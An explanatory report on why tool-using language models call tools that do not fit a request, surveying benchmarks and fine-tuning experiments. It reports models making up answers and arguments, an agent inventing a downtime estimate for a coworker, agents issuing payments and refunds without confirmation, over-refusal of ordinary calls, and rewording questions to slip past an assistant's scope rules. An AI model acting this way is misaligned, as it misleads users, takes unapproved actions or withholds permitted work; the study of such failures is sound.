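# Why tool-using language models force requests into tools that do not fit, and how preference optimisation teaches them to recognise the limits of their tools

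## How a model is given tools and when a request falls outside them

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. On its own it cannot look up a bank balance, send an email or read today's weather, so developers give it tools. A tool is a function outside the model. The model receives the function's name, purpose and parameters as part of its input, and when it outputs a request to use the function, other software runs it. This is called tool use, tool calling or function calling.

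The requests that a set of tools can fulfil are its coverage. An out-of-scope request is one that needs a tool but that none of the supplied tools can fulfil, alone or combined. Models often behave as though the coverage were wider than it is. Given an out-of-scope request, a model may call one of the supplied tools anyway, which is force-fitting, or it may call an invented tool, one that nobody supplied. Researchers have tried to train models out of both habits with pairs of good and bad responses, or of good and bad reasoning, so that a model learns to tell the user when its tools fall short. Both the habits and the training depend on the little information a model has about its tools.

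### The tool-calling loop

Take a case that Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, use to introduce their benchmark of when models should and should not call tools. A model has access only to a database of student records, and a user asks it for a student's grades. A simplified description of its one tool might look like this:

```
name:        get_student_record
description: Returns a student's name, date of birth,
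             home address and year of enrolment.
parameters:  student_id (text, required)
```

When the user asks for something the tool can do, such as look up the year student 4417 enrolled, the loop runs as follows.

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's request together with the tool description. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the descriptions go into the system message, the block of standing instructions that precedes the conversation.
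2. The model writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names `get_student_record` and gives 4417 as the `student_id`.
3. The application reads the call and runs the function on the database.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before it.
5. The model writes a reply for the user, or another tool call, in which case the loop goes round again.

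Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model also never receives the code behind a tool, so until the first result comes back, it has only the description to go on. Anthropic's *Define tools* ranks detailed descriptions as by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and advises developers to include what a tool does not return. Its example of a good description, for a stock-price tool, ends with a warning that the tool provides no other information about the stock or company. OpenAI's guide proposes an "intern test", which asks whether a person could use the function correctly with only what the model was given. The description above would pass for enrolment years, but a person asked for grades would have to infer that the tool does not return them because they are not among the four listed fields.

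The rest of the prompt can encourage the model to call a tool. Anthropic's software builds a system prompt that opens with a statement that the model has tools for answering the user's question, and Anthropic says this prompt is designed to instruct the model to use them. Ross and colleagues wrote a plainer prompt for models that don't have their own, and added an instruction to use a tool only if it directly answers the question.

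By default, the model may call no tool, one tool or several, but developers can override this. OpenAI offers one setting that requires at least one call and another that prohibits calls. Some of Anthropic's models also accept a forced call, though several of the newest, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject that setting with an error. Where the setting works, the software starts the model's reply for it, so the model cannot write anything before the call, including a refusal. A bad call under a forced setting results from the developer's choice, so it isn't evidence of whether the model can recognise the limits of its tools.

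### Five responses to a request for grades

Now the user asks for student 4417's grades, and the default setting applies. The model could call `get_student_record`, which would be force-fitting. This mistake is hard to catch because it causes no error. The tool exists, the argument has the right type, and the database returns a real record. OpenAI's strict mode guarantees that a call matches the format in the tool's description, but a correctly formatted call can still be the wrong one. The model must then write a reply using a record that contains a name, a birth date and an address but no grades. If it admits that the grades are missing, it has still wasted a call and fetched some personal data for no reason. If it makes up grades, the real record makes them more believable. If the tool takes an action, such as issuing a refund, the harm occurs before anyone reads the reply.

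Some of these calls may be reasonable. If the description had been only "Retrieves a student's record", it would have been sensible for the model to call the tool to find out whether the record included grades, and the thing to judge would be what it did with the result.

The second possibility is that the model calls `get_student_grades`, which does not exist. Software usually stops such a call. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, the server answers it with an "Unknown tool" error. Ordinary prose gets no such check, so if a model writes "I checked the grades system" without having called anything, the false claim reaches the user. Research papers often use "tool hallucination" for both force-fitting and invented tools, and some also use it for made-up tool arguments, which makes their figures hard to compare.

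Third, the model could skip the tools and state a grade. That grade would be made up, because the model could not have learned a particular student's marks, held in a private database, during training. The user would have no way to tell it from a real one.

Asking a question is a milder failure. "Which term do you mean?" sounds diligent, but no answer to it would make the records tool return grades. It costs the user a turn and implies that the grades are within reach. (An offer to fetch the enrolment record instead is another matter, since it already concedes the point.)

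The remaining option is to decline by telling the user that the available tools cannot retrieve grades, which is the right response here. Giving the same reply to the question about the enrolment year would be an over-refusal, the opposite failure. A training method that makes models decline more often can produce both correct refusals and over-refusals. Ross and colleagues sort responses into four kinds: any tool call, a direct answer, a follow-up question and an admission of inability.

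### Requests that resemble out-of-scope ones

A model should decline a request only when it lacks the tools for it. Three other kinds of request also should not trigger an immediate tool call, but they need different replies.

| Request to the records model | Kind | What is missing | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grades of student 4417 | Out-of-scope | A tool that returns grades | Decline |
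| The year a student enrolled, with no ID given | Underspecified | A required argument | Ask for the ID |
| The meaning of "matriculation" | Unnecessary to use a tool | Nothing | Answer directly |
| The address of student 4417, where the school has banned such requests | Forbidden | Permission | Refuse because of the rule |

An underspecified request is one the tools can handle but that lacks a required detail. Ross and colleagues create such requests by deleting one required detail from an answerable question. The risk is that the model will guess what is missing. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that if a user asks about the weather without giving a location, the company's Sonnet models in particular might fill in New York, whereas its Opus models are much more likely to ask.

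*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) defines "tool overuse" as reliance on tools for a task that the model could have completed from its own knowledge. The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on a set of grade-school maths problems. On more than half of them, the model called a tool although it could solve the problem unaided, and in some cases the tool turned a right answer into a wrong one. Overuse and force-fitting are easy to confuse because both produce surplus calls, but the model should answer unaided in the first case and decline in the second. Whether a model "could have answered unaided" is also not always clear-cut. Ross and colleagues left calculation questions out of their benchmark because a calculator makes the answer more reliable but takes extra time and computing, and developers will differ on whether that is worth it.

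A request is forbidden when a tool could handle it but the operator (the company or school that deploys the model) does not want the tool used that way. OpenAI advises developers to state in the system prompt when not to use each function. Developers can also restrict calls to an approved subset while keeping the full list in the prompt, so the model can still read about tools it may not call. Model Context Protocol allows a stronger restriction, where the server lists only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. If a school hides a tool from junior staff this way, a forbidden request becomes an out-of-scope one, because the model lacks the tool and has no rule to cite.

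### Near misses and changing tool lists

If a user asks a customer-service model about tomorrow's weather, the mismatch is plain from the topic, because none of the model's tools concerns weather. The records tool is harder to turn down because it is a near-miss tool, one that matches the topic of the request but not the function it needs. The request and the tool both concern a student, the user has supplied the ID that the tool requires, and in ordinary speech "student records" may well include grades. A model that matches only on subject matter will correctly reject the weather request but get the grades request wrong. To get both right, it has to check whether the function returns what the user wants.

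Ross and colleagues argue that earlier tests made rejection too easy because their tools were mostly unrelated to the question. To make the mismatch less obvious, they gave a language model a tool's description and asked it to write a related question that the tool could not answer. They describe this as a difficult task, and the model very occasionally wrote a question that the tool could answer.

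Whether a request is out of scope depends on the tools the model has been given. A request about grades, for example, becomes answerable when a grades tool is added to the list. The list may also differ from any list used in training. As Ross and colleagues point out, a model that has practised with a weather tool must not call it in a deployment that lacks one. Training therefore has to teach the model to compare each request with the current list, rather than teach it which topics to decline.

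A tool list can also change while a model is working. Model Context Protocol allows a list to be empty, to change over time and to vary with the caller's permissions, and the server can notify connected applications of a change. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) adds that applications may keep a copy of the list for as long as the server allows; an example in the specification sets five minutes. A model working from an old copy could call a tool that the server has since withdrawn, and would get the same "Unknown tool" error as if it had invented the tool.

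When there are many tools, the prompt may not list them all. OpenAI suggests that developers start each turn with fewer than 20 functions, and its newer models can search for others and load them on demand. A model that can do this should search for a grades tool before it declines a request for grades. Some tools also have no fixed limits. Anthropic publishes the description of a tool that runs shell commands on a computer, and whether it could fetch student 4417's grades depends on what that computer can access.

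### The older problem of out-of-scope intents

Engineers faced a simpler version of this problem before language models called tools. Many dialogue systems use an intent classifier, which assigns each request to one of a fixed set of intents such as "check balance" or "report lost card". If the classifier has no "none of these" option, it misroutes requests that fall outside the set. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) review the remedies in *DROID*. The simplest is to reject a request when the classifier's confidence in its best guess falls below a threshold, which they consider brittle because it depends on how well the confidence scores are calibrated. Another is to add a "none of these" class and train it on artificial out-of-scope examples, which are either blends of the internal representations of two known intents or unrelated questions from another dataset. Their own system combines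 the extra class with a threshold. Other researchers have made the system ask a clarifying question when the classifier's confidence is low, or have prompted a large language model to classify requests, which takes more time and computing.

Much of what these remedies rely on is missing when a model uses tools. An intent classifier learns each class from examples, and its classes stay fixed until someone retrains it. A tool-using model may first encounter its tools in the prompt, described in a few sentences, and the next prompt may list different ones, so a threshold that suits one list may fail on another. The model must also consider combinations of tools. Because it writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed set, it can name a tool that does not exist. It also has no separate "none of these" option. Declining is just another response it might write, and how readily it declines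 depends largely on its training.

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), this teaches it the basic format of tool calls and how to select a tool. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen one. Lambert suggests that this can improve decisions about when to call a tool and when to answer directly.

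## Benchmarks that count calls to tools that do not fit

A model's measured rate of force-fitting depends on which requests the test includes and what it counts as a success. The most widely used test counts almost any response without a tool call as a success.

### BFCL's irrelevance category

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present what has become the usual benchmark for function calling in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Most of its questions check whether a model can write a correct call. In the irrelevance category, none of the supplied functions is relevant to the request, so the model should call nothing (*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, 2025). EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a documentation page for evaluation software, lists 240 irrelevance questions in the main set and 884 in the "live" set, which came from users. The whole benchmark has 5,106 questions.

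*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reprints one of these test cases. The user wants the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only function calculates body mass index from a person's weight and height. The request and the function share only the word "height". The request isn't strictly out of scope, since a model can work out the answer, 25 square metres, without a tool. That answer passes, but so would a wrong answer, a refusal or a pointless question about the triangle, because, as Ross and colleagues note, BFCL checks only whether the model made a call.

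The 2024 models that Ross and colleagues compared varied widely on this category. GPT-4o avoided a call on 83.8% of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B on only 36.5%. Ross and colleagues still thought the category was beginning to saturate, meaning that top scores were getting too close to the maximum to tell models apart. A later result in *Pelican-VL 1.0* (2025) fits that view. Its model for controlling robots scored 85.4% on irrelevance but only 46% on the whole leaderboard, and under 30% on conversations that needed calls over several turns. This is only one robotics model and can't represent the field, but for this model, not calling an obviously unsuitable function was among the easier parts of the benchmark.

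A model that never called a tool would score 100% on irrelevance, so an irrelevance score means little without the model's score on ordinary calling questions, which shows whether it refuses too often. BFCL's relevance category, where the model should make some call, is a weaker check on over-refusal because EvalScope lists only 16 questions there, so each one moves the score by about six points.

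### Asking the model whether a task is solvable

According to Ross and colleagues, ToolBeHonest, a benchmark from 2024, asks models to classify tasks as solvable or not with the tools they have. A model that labels an impossible task "solvable" has presumably overestimated what a tool can do or assumed a tool that isn't there. The benchmark tests the judgement a model needs in order to decline, but only indirectly, because the model never has to act on its answer. A model might correctly label the grades request unsolvable when asked to classify it, and still call the records tool when a user asks for the grades.

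*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes FAIL-TALMS (Treviño and colleagues, 2025) as a test of how agents handle ambiguous requests and unavailable tools. Including both in one benchmark is useful because they call for different responses.

### How When2Call works

Ross and colleagues built When2Call to record what a model does when it doesn't call a tool. Every test question comes with four prepared answers: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and a statement that the model can't answer.

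They started from questions that people had contributed to BFCL. Mixtral 8x22B, an open language model, filtered out those that a sufficiently knowledgeable model could answer without tools. Each remaining question yielded up to three test questions. One was the original, with its tool call as the right answer. Mixtral also rewrote the original without one required detail, so the right answer became a follow-up question. It wrote the out-of-scope requests based on the tools' descriptions, with instructions to keep them short and give specific details.

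This produced 3,652 test questions. The right answer is a tool call for 1,295 of them, a follow-up question for 1,062 and "unable to answer" for the other 1,295. A direct answer is never right, because every question needs live information, a database or another specialised tool. In 258 cases the model receives no tools, so any call must be to an invented one. Ross and colleagues use the term "tool hallucination" only for those cases, so their rate counts calls to invented tools but not calls to real tools that do not fit.

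For open models, whose weights anyone can download, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusts for length and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, so nobody has to interpret a written reply. The method takes little computing and is repeatable, but the model only ranks answers that Mixtral wrote and never composes its own. As a check, Ross and colleagues had two small models of their own write free replies, which GPT-4 Turbo sorted into the four types. The two methods gave similar scores for models with only ordinary tool training.

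Ross and colleagues checked 50 of the synthetic out-of-scope questions by hand. None could be answered with the supplied tool, but nine had other problems. Four referred to things that nobody had mentioned, two were vague, and three could be partly answered without a tool. For example, a model could respond to a request for a forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone by saying that the trees will grow a moderate amount. That is a poor answer but not quite a fabrication, although the scoring treats it as one.

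### What the models of 2024 did

Ross and colleagues tested 15 open models from the Llama, Qwen and xLAM families, none of them trained on When2Call. Their accuracy ranged from 43% to 54%, while a model that always chose the tool call would have scored 35%. Size helped very little, and the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, had the highest accuracy even though it got only 23% of BFCL's ordinary live calls right.

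The paper breaks the choices down by type of question for four of the models. The first four columns of figures below give each model's choices on the 1,295 out-of-scope questions. The last column gives the model's score on BFCL's irrelevance category.

| Model | Tool call | Follow-up question | Direct answer | Unable to answer (right) | BFCL irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 9% | 8% | 4% | 37% |
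| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35% | 50% | 9% | 6% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 37% | 46% | 13% | 4% | 61% |
| xLAM 7B | 24% | 44% | 19% | 13% | 80% |

Llama 3.1 70B nearly always chose the call. About 150 of its 1,030 wrong calls here were to invented tools, since it chose a call on 57% of the questions that came without any tools. The remaining 880 or so were force-fitting. When a required detail was missing, it also chose the call on 95% of the questions where it should have asked for the detail.

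The Qwen and xLAM models erred differently. They usually avoided the call, but then tended to ask the user a follow-up question that could not have helped. Ross and colleagues considered whether low scores meant that models always call tools, and concluded that this was true only of the Llama models. A model can therefore avoid most of these calls and still almost never tell the user that its tools fall short.

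The table doesn't show what causes these habits. Ross and colleagues suspect the training data, which contained few examples of models admitting inability, but they compared finished models that differ in many other ways. They also couldn't explain the weak effect of model size and called for more research on it.

Closed models do not expose the probabilities that the main method needs, so Ross and colleagues instead scored three GPT-4 models on their free-form replies to 300 of the questions, 100 for each type of correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo got 64% right, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-4o mini 54%. These scores are higher than those of the open models, but they come from a different method and a small sample, and GPT-4 Turbo also classified the replies.

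The invented-tool rates for these three, 22%, 26% and 41%, deserve even less weight. By the paper's count, the subset has only 18 questions without tools, so a single reply changes a rate by more than five percentage points. Neither 26% nor 41% is possible with 18 questions, so either the count or the rates must be slightly off. The rates are some evidence that closed models of the time also invented tools, but they are too imprecise to rank the three.

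### Why a good BFCL score predicts little

xLAM 7B had the best irrelevance score of the 15 open models and the lowest accuracy on When2Call. Its family's training data goes some way to explain this. *APIGen* (2024), which describes the data behind two early xLAM models, states that the team added examples of unsuitable tools because BFCL tests for them. In one, the user asks about the weather in Palo Alto and the only tool looks up house prices. In another, there is a weather tool, but it takes no date and the user wants a particular day. For both, the correct output is "an empty tool call or a concise explanation". Training of this kind teaches a model to hold back, but an empty call tells the user nothing, and the same output serves for two quite different problems.

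Ross and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to When2Call's subtler mismatches and to its requirement that the model choose the right alternative to a call. Their breakdown makes it possible to estimate how much each reason matters. If When2Call's out-of-scope questions followed BFCL's rule, under which anything except a call passes, xLAM 7B would score 76%, close to its 80% on BFCL, and Qwen 2.5 72B would score 63%, against 61% on BFCL. For these models, most of the gap comes from When2Call's stricter rule. Llama 3.1 70B would score about 20%, well below its 37% on BFCL, which suggests that it was more likely to call related tools than unrelated ones. The comparison is rough, because BFCL scores written output and When2Call scores a choice among prepared answers.

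A model can also score poorly on irrelevance but well on When2Call. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 36% on BFCL irrelevance, by far the lowest of the three GPT-4 models, yet it did best on When2Call. A developer therefore can't tell from a high or low irrelevance score whether a model will admit that it lacks a tool.

### Small models in November 2026

All of those models date from 2024. The more recent *System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) compares nine open models small enough to run on one 48-gigabyte graphics card. The requests concern 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research, split into lists of 42 and 115. Both lists exceed OpenAI's suggested limit of 20 functions. Each model received the request and the tools but no system prompt, so it had no instructions on when not to call a tool.

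Tzanis and Klontzas sort the 307 out-of-scope requests by how they fail to fit the tools. When a request had nothing to do with the tools, the models declined 98% of the time on average with their written reasoning switched off, and 99% with it on. When a request was related to the tools but needed a function that none of them provided, the rate fell to 73% with reasoning off and 82% with it on. The models did worst when a suitable tool existed but could not handle the user's type of input, such as an ultrasound image given to a tool for CT scans. They declined only 44% of these requests with reasoning off and 51% with it on.

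In the wrong-input requests, the tool's name, topic and function all match the request, and the only mismatch may be with a few words in its description about what input it accepts.

Tzanis and Klontzas counted any answer without a call as a decline, as BFCL does. A model that asked a useless follow-up question, as Qwen 2.5 did on When2Call, or made up a result would therefore have counted as declining. The true rates of declining may be lower than reported, but the rates of force-fitting, which cover the answers that did contain a call, are more reliable.

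The nine models also differed greatly from one another. The table gives the share of out-of-scope requests each model declined and the share of the 1,645 complete requests for which it called the right tool. A complete request is one that a tool could fulfil and that gave every required detail.

| Model | Declined, reasoning off | Declined, reasoning on | Right tool, reasoning off | Right tool, reasoning on |
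|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 94% | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 85% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73% | 77% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 88% | 81% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 74% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 41% | 69% | 96% | 93% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81% | 70% | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 77% | 86% | 98% | 97% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B | 55% | 77% | 94% | 95% |

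(Muse Glimmer has no setting that turns reasoning off, so its lowest level stands in.)

The two models that declined the most out-of-scope requests also often failed to make a call when the request was complete. With reasoning on, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B declined 97% of out-of-scope requests but made no call on 36.5% of complete ones. Gemma 4 E4B made no call on 24.3% of complete requests. This looks more like a general tendency to call too little than knowledge of what the tools can do. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with reasoning on came closest to both declining out-of-scope requests and making calls for complete ones, but it still made a call on one out-of-scope request in seven.

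Newer models did not reliably do better. Qwen3.8-27B declined less often than Qwen3.5-27B whether reasoning was on or off, and only half as often with it off. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of declining for six models and lowered it for three.

In more than 30,000 calls, none of the nine models named a tool that was not on the list. In 2024, Llama 3.1 8B chose an invented tool on two-thirds of When2Call's no-tool questions. The difference does not necessarily show that models have improved, because Tzanis and Klontzas always supplied dozens of real tools, and a model with plenty of tools to choose from has less occasion to make one up. The nine models did invent argument values, such as file paths and settings that the user had never mentioned, in at least 5.5% to 19.7% of their calls. Whether these data show a serious "tool hallucination" problem or none therefore depends on whether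 the term covers made-up arguments.

Tzanis and Klontzas ran the comparison to evaluate their own alternative, an agent that uses a decision model to score a fixed list of options and writes no text. The list contains every tool plus "none of these", an option that intent classifiers can have but tool-using language models lack. The agent then checks whether the chosen tool can do what the user wants. On related requests that needed a missing function, agents of this design declined 97% of the time on average, and none of them left more than 3.3% of complete requests without a call. Two of the decision models derive from Qwen3.5-27B and declined 280 and 290 of the 307 out-of-scope requests, compared with 248 for Qwen3.5-27B in its better mode. The explicit option may have helped, but the decision models also had specialised training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the option alone.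 On requests with the wrong type of input, these agents declined only 57% of the time.

This comparison did not include the largest closed models of 2026. The results for models that fit on one graphics card do not show how the largest ones would behave.

### Simulated workplaces

In the tests so far, the model gets one request and a list of tools, and responds once. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines agents in the middle of longer jobs. The idea came partly from an incident in a simulated software company. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to ask the simulated chief technology officer for approval to take down some code repositories. The officer asked how long they would be offline. The agent replied, "The inspection should take about 1-2 weeks," although it had no information about this.

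To test this behaviour repeatedly, Zhang and colleagues let agents work until a coworker was about to reply, then froze the job. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote replies in which the coworker asks for a fact that the agent doesn't have. Each model under test then received the entire frozen history and produced one next step. o4-mini also scored these steps, giving two points if the agent recognised that it couldn't answer, one if it looked for the answer elsewhere, and none if it made up an answer, failed to notice the question or treated the job as finished.

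Among models with complete results, the share of zero scores ran from 32% for GPT-4o to 50% for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. Zhang and colleagues call these questions "out of scope queries", though the agent has a working messaging tool and lacks the information to answer. This is related to force-fitting because the agent takes a convenient action, sending a reply, even though the reply has no basis. The zero scores also include cases where the agent overlooked the question rather than making up an answer.

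Another part of the benchmark comes closer to force-fitting, because its instructions require something that the software doesn't offer. One task tells the agent to sort a list of incidents by "Company eye", a randomly generated column name. GPT-4o opened the list of columns, saw "Company" and "Incident state", and selected "Company". It could have reported that the task was infeasible, but didn't. This is a near miss in a graphical interface, since "Company" resembles what the user asked for and selecting it causes no error. Among models with complete results, again, between 41% and 65% of responses to such infeasible tasks scored zero.

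The judge in this benchmark is unreliable. On 160 responses that people had also scored, o4-mini agreed with them 76% of the time and identified 79% of the zero scores. When Zhang and colleagues ran it again with some randomness in its output, it matched its own earlier scores only 82% to 85% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by half a percentage point on the unanswerable questions, which is far too little to be meaningful with this judge. The gap between 32% and 50% is harder to dismiss, though the judge could favour one model's style of writing.

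Zhang and colleagues searched earlier benchmarks for situations in which agents tend to go wrong, and selected the moments just before the mistake. A rate of 41% therefore means that a model fails at 41% of these moments, which may be rare in ordinary use.

### Agents told to keep to one purpose

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of scope, the one set by a model's instructions. It puts general-knowledge questions to 21 assistants whose system prompts limit them to narrow jobs, such as booking medical appointments. The underlying models can easily answer these questions, but their instructions forbid it. A correct refusal therefore requires the model to follow a rule, so the benchmark does not directly measure whether the model can tell what its tools can do.

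The benchmark is still informative because it disguises its questions by changing what they appear to be about while keeping the task the same. The appointment assistant refused to write a mixed number as an improper fraction. Lei and colleagues then had a language model reword the question as part of a compliance audit of Ms Johnson's "mixed-number transaction", and the assistant did the conversion.

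Open models refused far fewer of the disguised questions than the plain ones. Qwen-3 235B refused 99% of the plain questions and 29% of the disguised ones, while Llama 3.3 70B refused 70% and 4%. Some closed models from 2025 did much better. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both kinds and accepted nearly all the legitimate requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99% of the disguised questions. GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 98% on plain questions to 63% on disguised ones.

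A tool that almost fits a request creates a similar difficulty, though nobody intends it to. A model that judges requests by how they sound will call the ill-fitting tool and will also be fooled by disguised requests. But a model might still have one skill without the other, because it could follow its operator's rules strictly and misread its tool descriptions, or read the descriptions correctly and break the rules.

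Lei and colleagues also found that one lapse makes others more likely. After Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, had answered a disguised question, its refusal rate on plain off-topic questions dropped from nearly 100% to 53%. Tests that give the model a single request, such as When2Call, would miss an effect like this. The experiment doesn't address whether a force-fitted call also makes the next one more likely.

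### From test rates to real requests

Out-of-scope requests make up 35% of When2Call and 16% of the main benchmark in *System 1 agents*. The researchers chose those proportions, which don't estimate how often real users ask for something their tools can't do. The wording is also tidier than in real use, because Tzanis and Klontzas modelled their requests on explicit instructions from researchers, and Mixtral was instructed to be specific.

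The choice of model depends heavily on the proportion of requests that are out of scope. If 20 of every 1,000 requests were out of scope and the other 980 were complete, then at the rates Tzanis and Klontzas measured, Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning off would force-fit about four of the 20 and leave about seven of the 980 without a call. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B with reasoning on would usually force-fit one or none of the 20, but would leave about 360 of the 980 without a call. Nemotron would rank first on a test of out-of-scope requests alone, but it would be by far the worse choice for most applications, unless a single wrong call could do serious damage.

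## Why training data and scoring rules favour a call over a refusal

Benchmarks measure how often models force-fit, but not why. One explanation is that tool-use training examples nearly always end in a call, so a model learns to make a call whenever its prompt lists tools. Another is that common scoring rules give zero for both a wrong call and a refusal, so a call never scores lower than a refusal and might score higher. Either could affect a model that writes no reasoning before it answers, so both are separate from the suspicion that reasoning training adds to the problem.

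### What the training examples contain

A typical example in a public tool-use dataset consists of a list of tools, a user's request and a correct call. A model that imitates thousands of these learns how to pick a tool and fill in its arguments. It may also learn the unintended rule that a prompt with tools in it should get a call. Every such example fits this rule, and only examples in which tools are present but the right response is not a call would contradict it.

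Ross and colleagues found many fewer examples of that kind in the public datasets. They name Glaive v2 as the only public set that covers requests with no suitable tool or with a missing detail. Their survey is open to some dispute, because Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, drew no-call examples from APIGen, which Ross and colleagues list as lacking these cases. Even so, a shortage in the data is only circumstantial evidence. A proper test changes a model's training examples and keeps everything else the same.

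### Changing the examples for one model

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, ran a test of this kind on Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. Before extra training, the model correctly avoided a call on 213 of the 240 irrelevance questions in BFCL's main set, or 88.8%. They then trained several versions by supervised fine-tuning, each on about 21,000 examples. About 6,000 of these came from a simulated office assistant with tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks, and the other 15,000 from three public datasets.

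The first version had the opposite problem. Some public examples contained stock refusals, such as "I don't have access to tools that can do this", and the model learned the phrase without learning when it applied. It made no call on 374 of 400 simple questions that needed one, and in 255 of those replies it said it lacked access to the tool it had just received. Its irrelevance score rose to 95.8%, but only because it refused nearly everything. It still completed over 99% of the office tasks of the kinds it had trained on, so a developer who tested only on those would not have noticed the problem.

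Kovalenko and Redchych then removed the 1,751 public examples with stock refusals and limited the number of others that opened without a call. Every remaining public example contained a call. The retrained model again called a tool on all 400 simple questions, but its irrelevance score fell to 75.0%, well below its starting score. In the failures they inspected, the model had called the function closest in topic and made up any arguments missing from the request. For example, it called a tool that computes the internal rate of return when asked for an external one, and it entered "Lion" as the identifier of a gene variant when asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait.

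About 7% of the examples in this cleaned mix opened without a call. Most were office tasks in which the assistant first had to ask the user something, and none showed a tool that looked suitable but wasn't. Since supervised fine-tuning only imitates examples and doesn't score success, the drop must have come from the examples rather than a scoring rule.

Two attempts to fix this followed. In one, Kovalenko and Redchych took a tenth of the office tasks, deleted the tool each needed, and trained the model to reply that it lacked that capability. The irrelevance score didn't change, because the model had learned to decline when a tool was missing, whereas BFCL's questions come with a tool that doesn't fit.

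For the other repair, Kovalenko and Redchych took public requests that had originally led to a call and replaced their tools with one to three tools on a similar topic from other examples. They gave 6,000 of these requests to the untrained model and kept only the 3,831 it declined, in case a replacement tool could do the job. They used 1,500 of these to replace ordinary public examples, and the irrelevance score rose from 75.0% to 89.6%.

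| Version of Qwen3-4B | Irrelevance, main set | Irrelevance, live set | Correct calls, main set | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed irreversible calls in shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 88.8% | 81.1% | 88.0% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Public data with stock refusals | 95.8% | 87.6% | 31.4% | 79.0% | 37 |
| Stock refusals removed | 75.0% | 74.4% | 84.8% | 82.6% | 24 |
| Plus "tool absent" refusals | 75.0% | 66.4% | 87.0% | 77.9% | 42 |
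| Plus near-miss refusals | 89.6% | 77.6% | 86.7% | 73.9% | 64 |

The near-miss version's accuracy on ordinary calls also rose slightly, so it didn't earn its score by refusing everything, as the first version had. But it did worse on 547 tasks in a simulated online shop, shown in the last two columns. None of the versions had seen the shop's tools in training. The near-miss version completed 8.8 percentage points fewer of these tasks than the version trained without near-miss examples. It paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation 64 times, up from 24, and its success rate at refunding delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the contrast between calling a tool that fits and declining one that doesn't led the model to skip the step in between, where it should ask the user to confirm.

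This is good evidence that lopsided data can cause force-fitting, but weaker evidence that near-miss examples fix it. The repaired model beat the untrained one by only two questions out of 240, which is well within chance, and still scored below it on the live set. Kovalenko and Redchych also used the untrained model's own refusals as the answers to imitate, and discarded every case where that model had made a call. The training therefore contained nothing that the model couldn't already do. It restored a skill that the other data had damaged, which leaves open whether harder examples could improve a model beyond its starting point.

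The damage also varied by model. The cleaned data reduced the irrelevance score of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 81.2% to 35.4%, but left Falcon3-3B's unchanged at a poor 34%. All the models had at most four billion parameters, and each fine-tuned version comes from a single training run.

### Three synthetic training sets

In the experiment by Greenstein and colleagues, fine-tuning had the opposite effect. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B on datasets of equal size: one of their own, one drawn from ToolACE and one drawn from APIGen. All three datasets included requests for which the right response was no call. Before this training, the model made wrong calls on all but three (1.3%) of BFCL's 240 irrelevance questions. Afterwards, the three copies made wrong calls on 17, 11 and 6 of them respectively.

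A modest number of no-call examples got rid of nearly all the wrong calls. Every remaining error was a call to a tool that overlapped with the request in its name or parameters. For the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas", the copy trained on the team's own data called a tool named `lawsuit_search`. Both concern law, but a list of court cases would not tell the user what the speed limit is.

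Greenstein and colleagues designed the study to test whether more varied wording and argument values make better training data. Every training set included no-call examples, so the study can't isolate their effect. The counts of 17, 11 and 6 wrong calls also don't rank the datasets by quality. The copy with 17 wrong calls had the best overall accuracy across the BFCL categories they tested, at 85.2%. It also got 82.0% of the simple Python calls right, while the copy with six wrong calls got 61.5%.

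The low error counts also depend on the test. The copy trained on the team's own data got only 31.2% of no-call requests from APIGen right when a language model judged its complete responses against reference answers. Those requests differ from BFCL's, and so does the scoring, since BFCL counts any response without a call as correct.

Together, the two experiments suggest that the content of the no-call examples in a dataset matters more than their number. Ross and colleagues tried the easiest kind to make, pairing general questions with randomly chosen, unrelated tools. Their model's When2Call score improved, but the model then called tools too rarely when it needed them.

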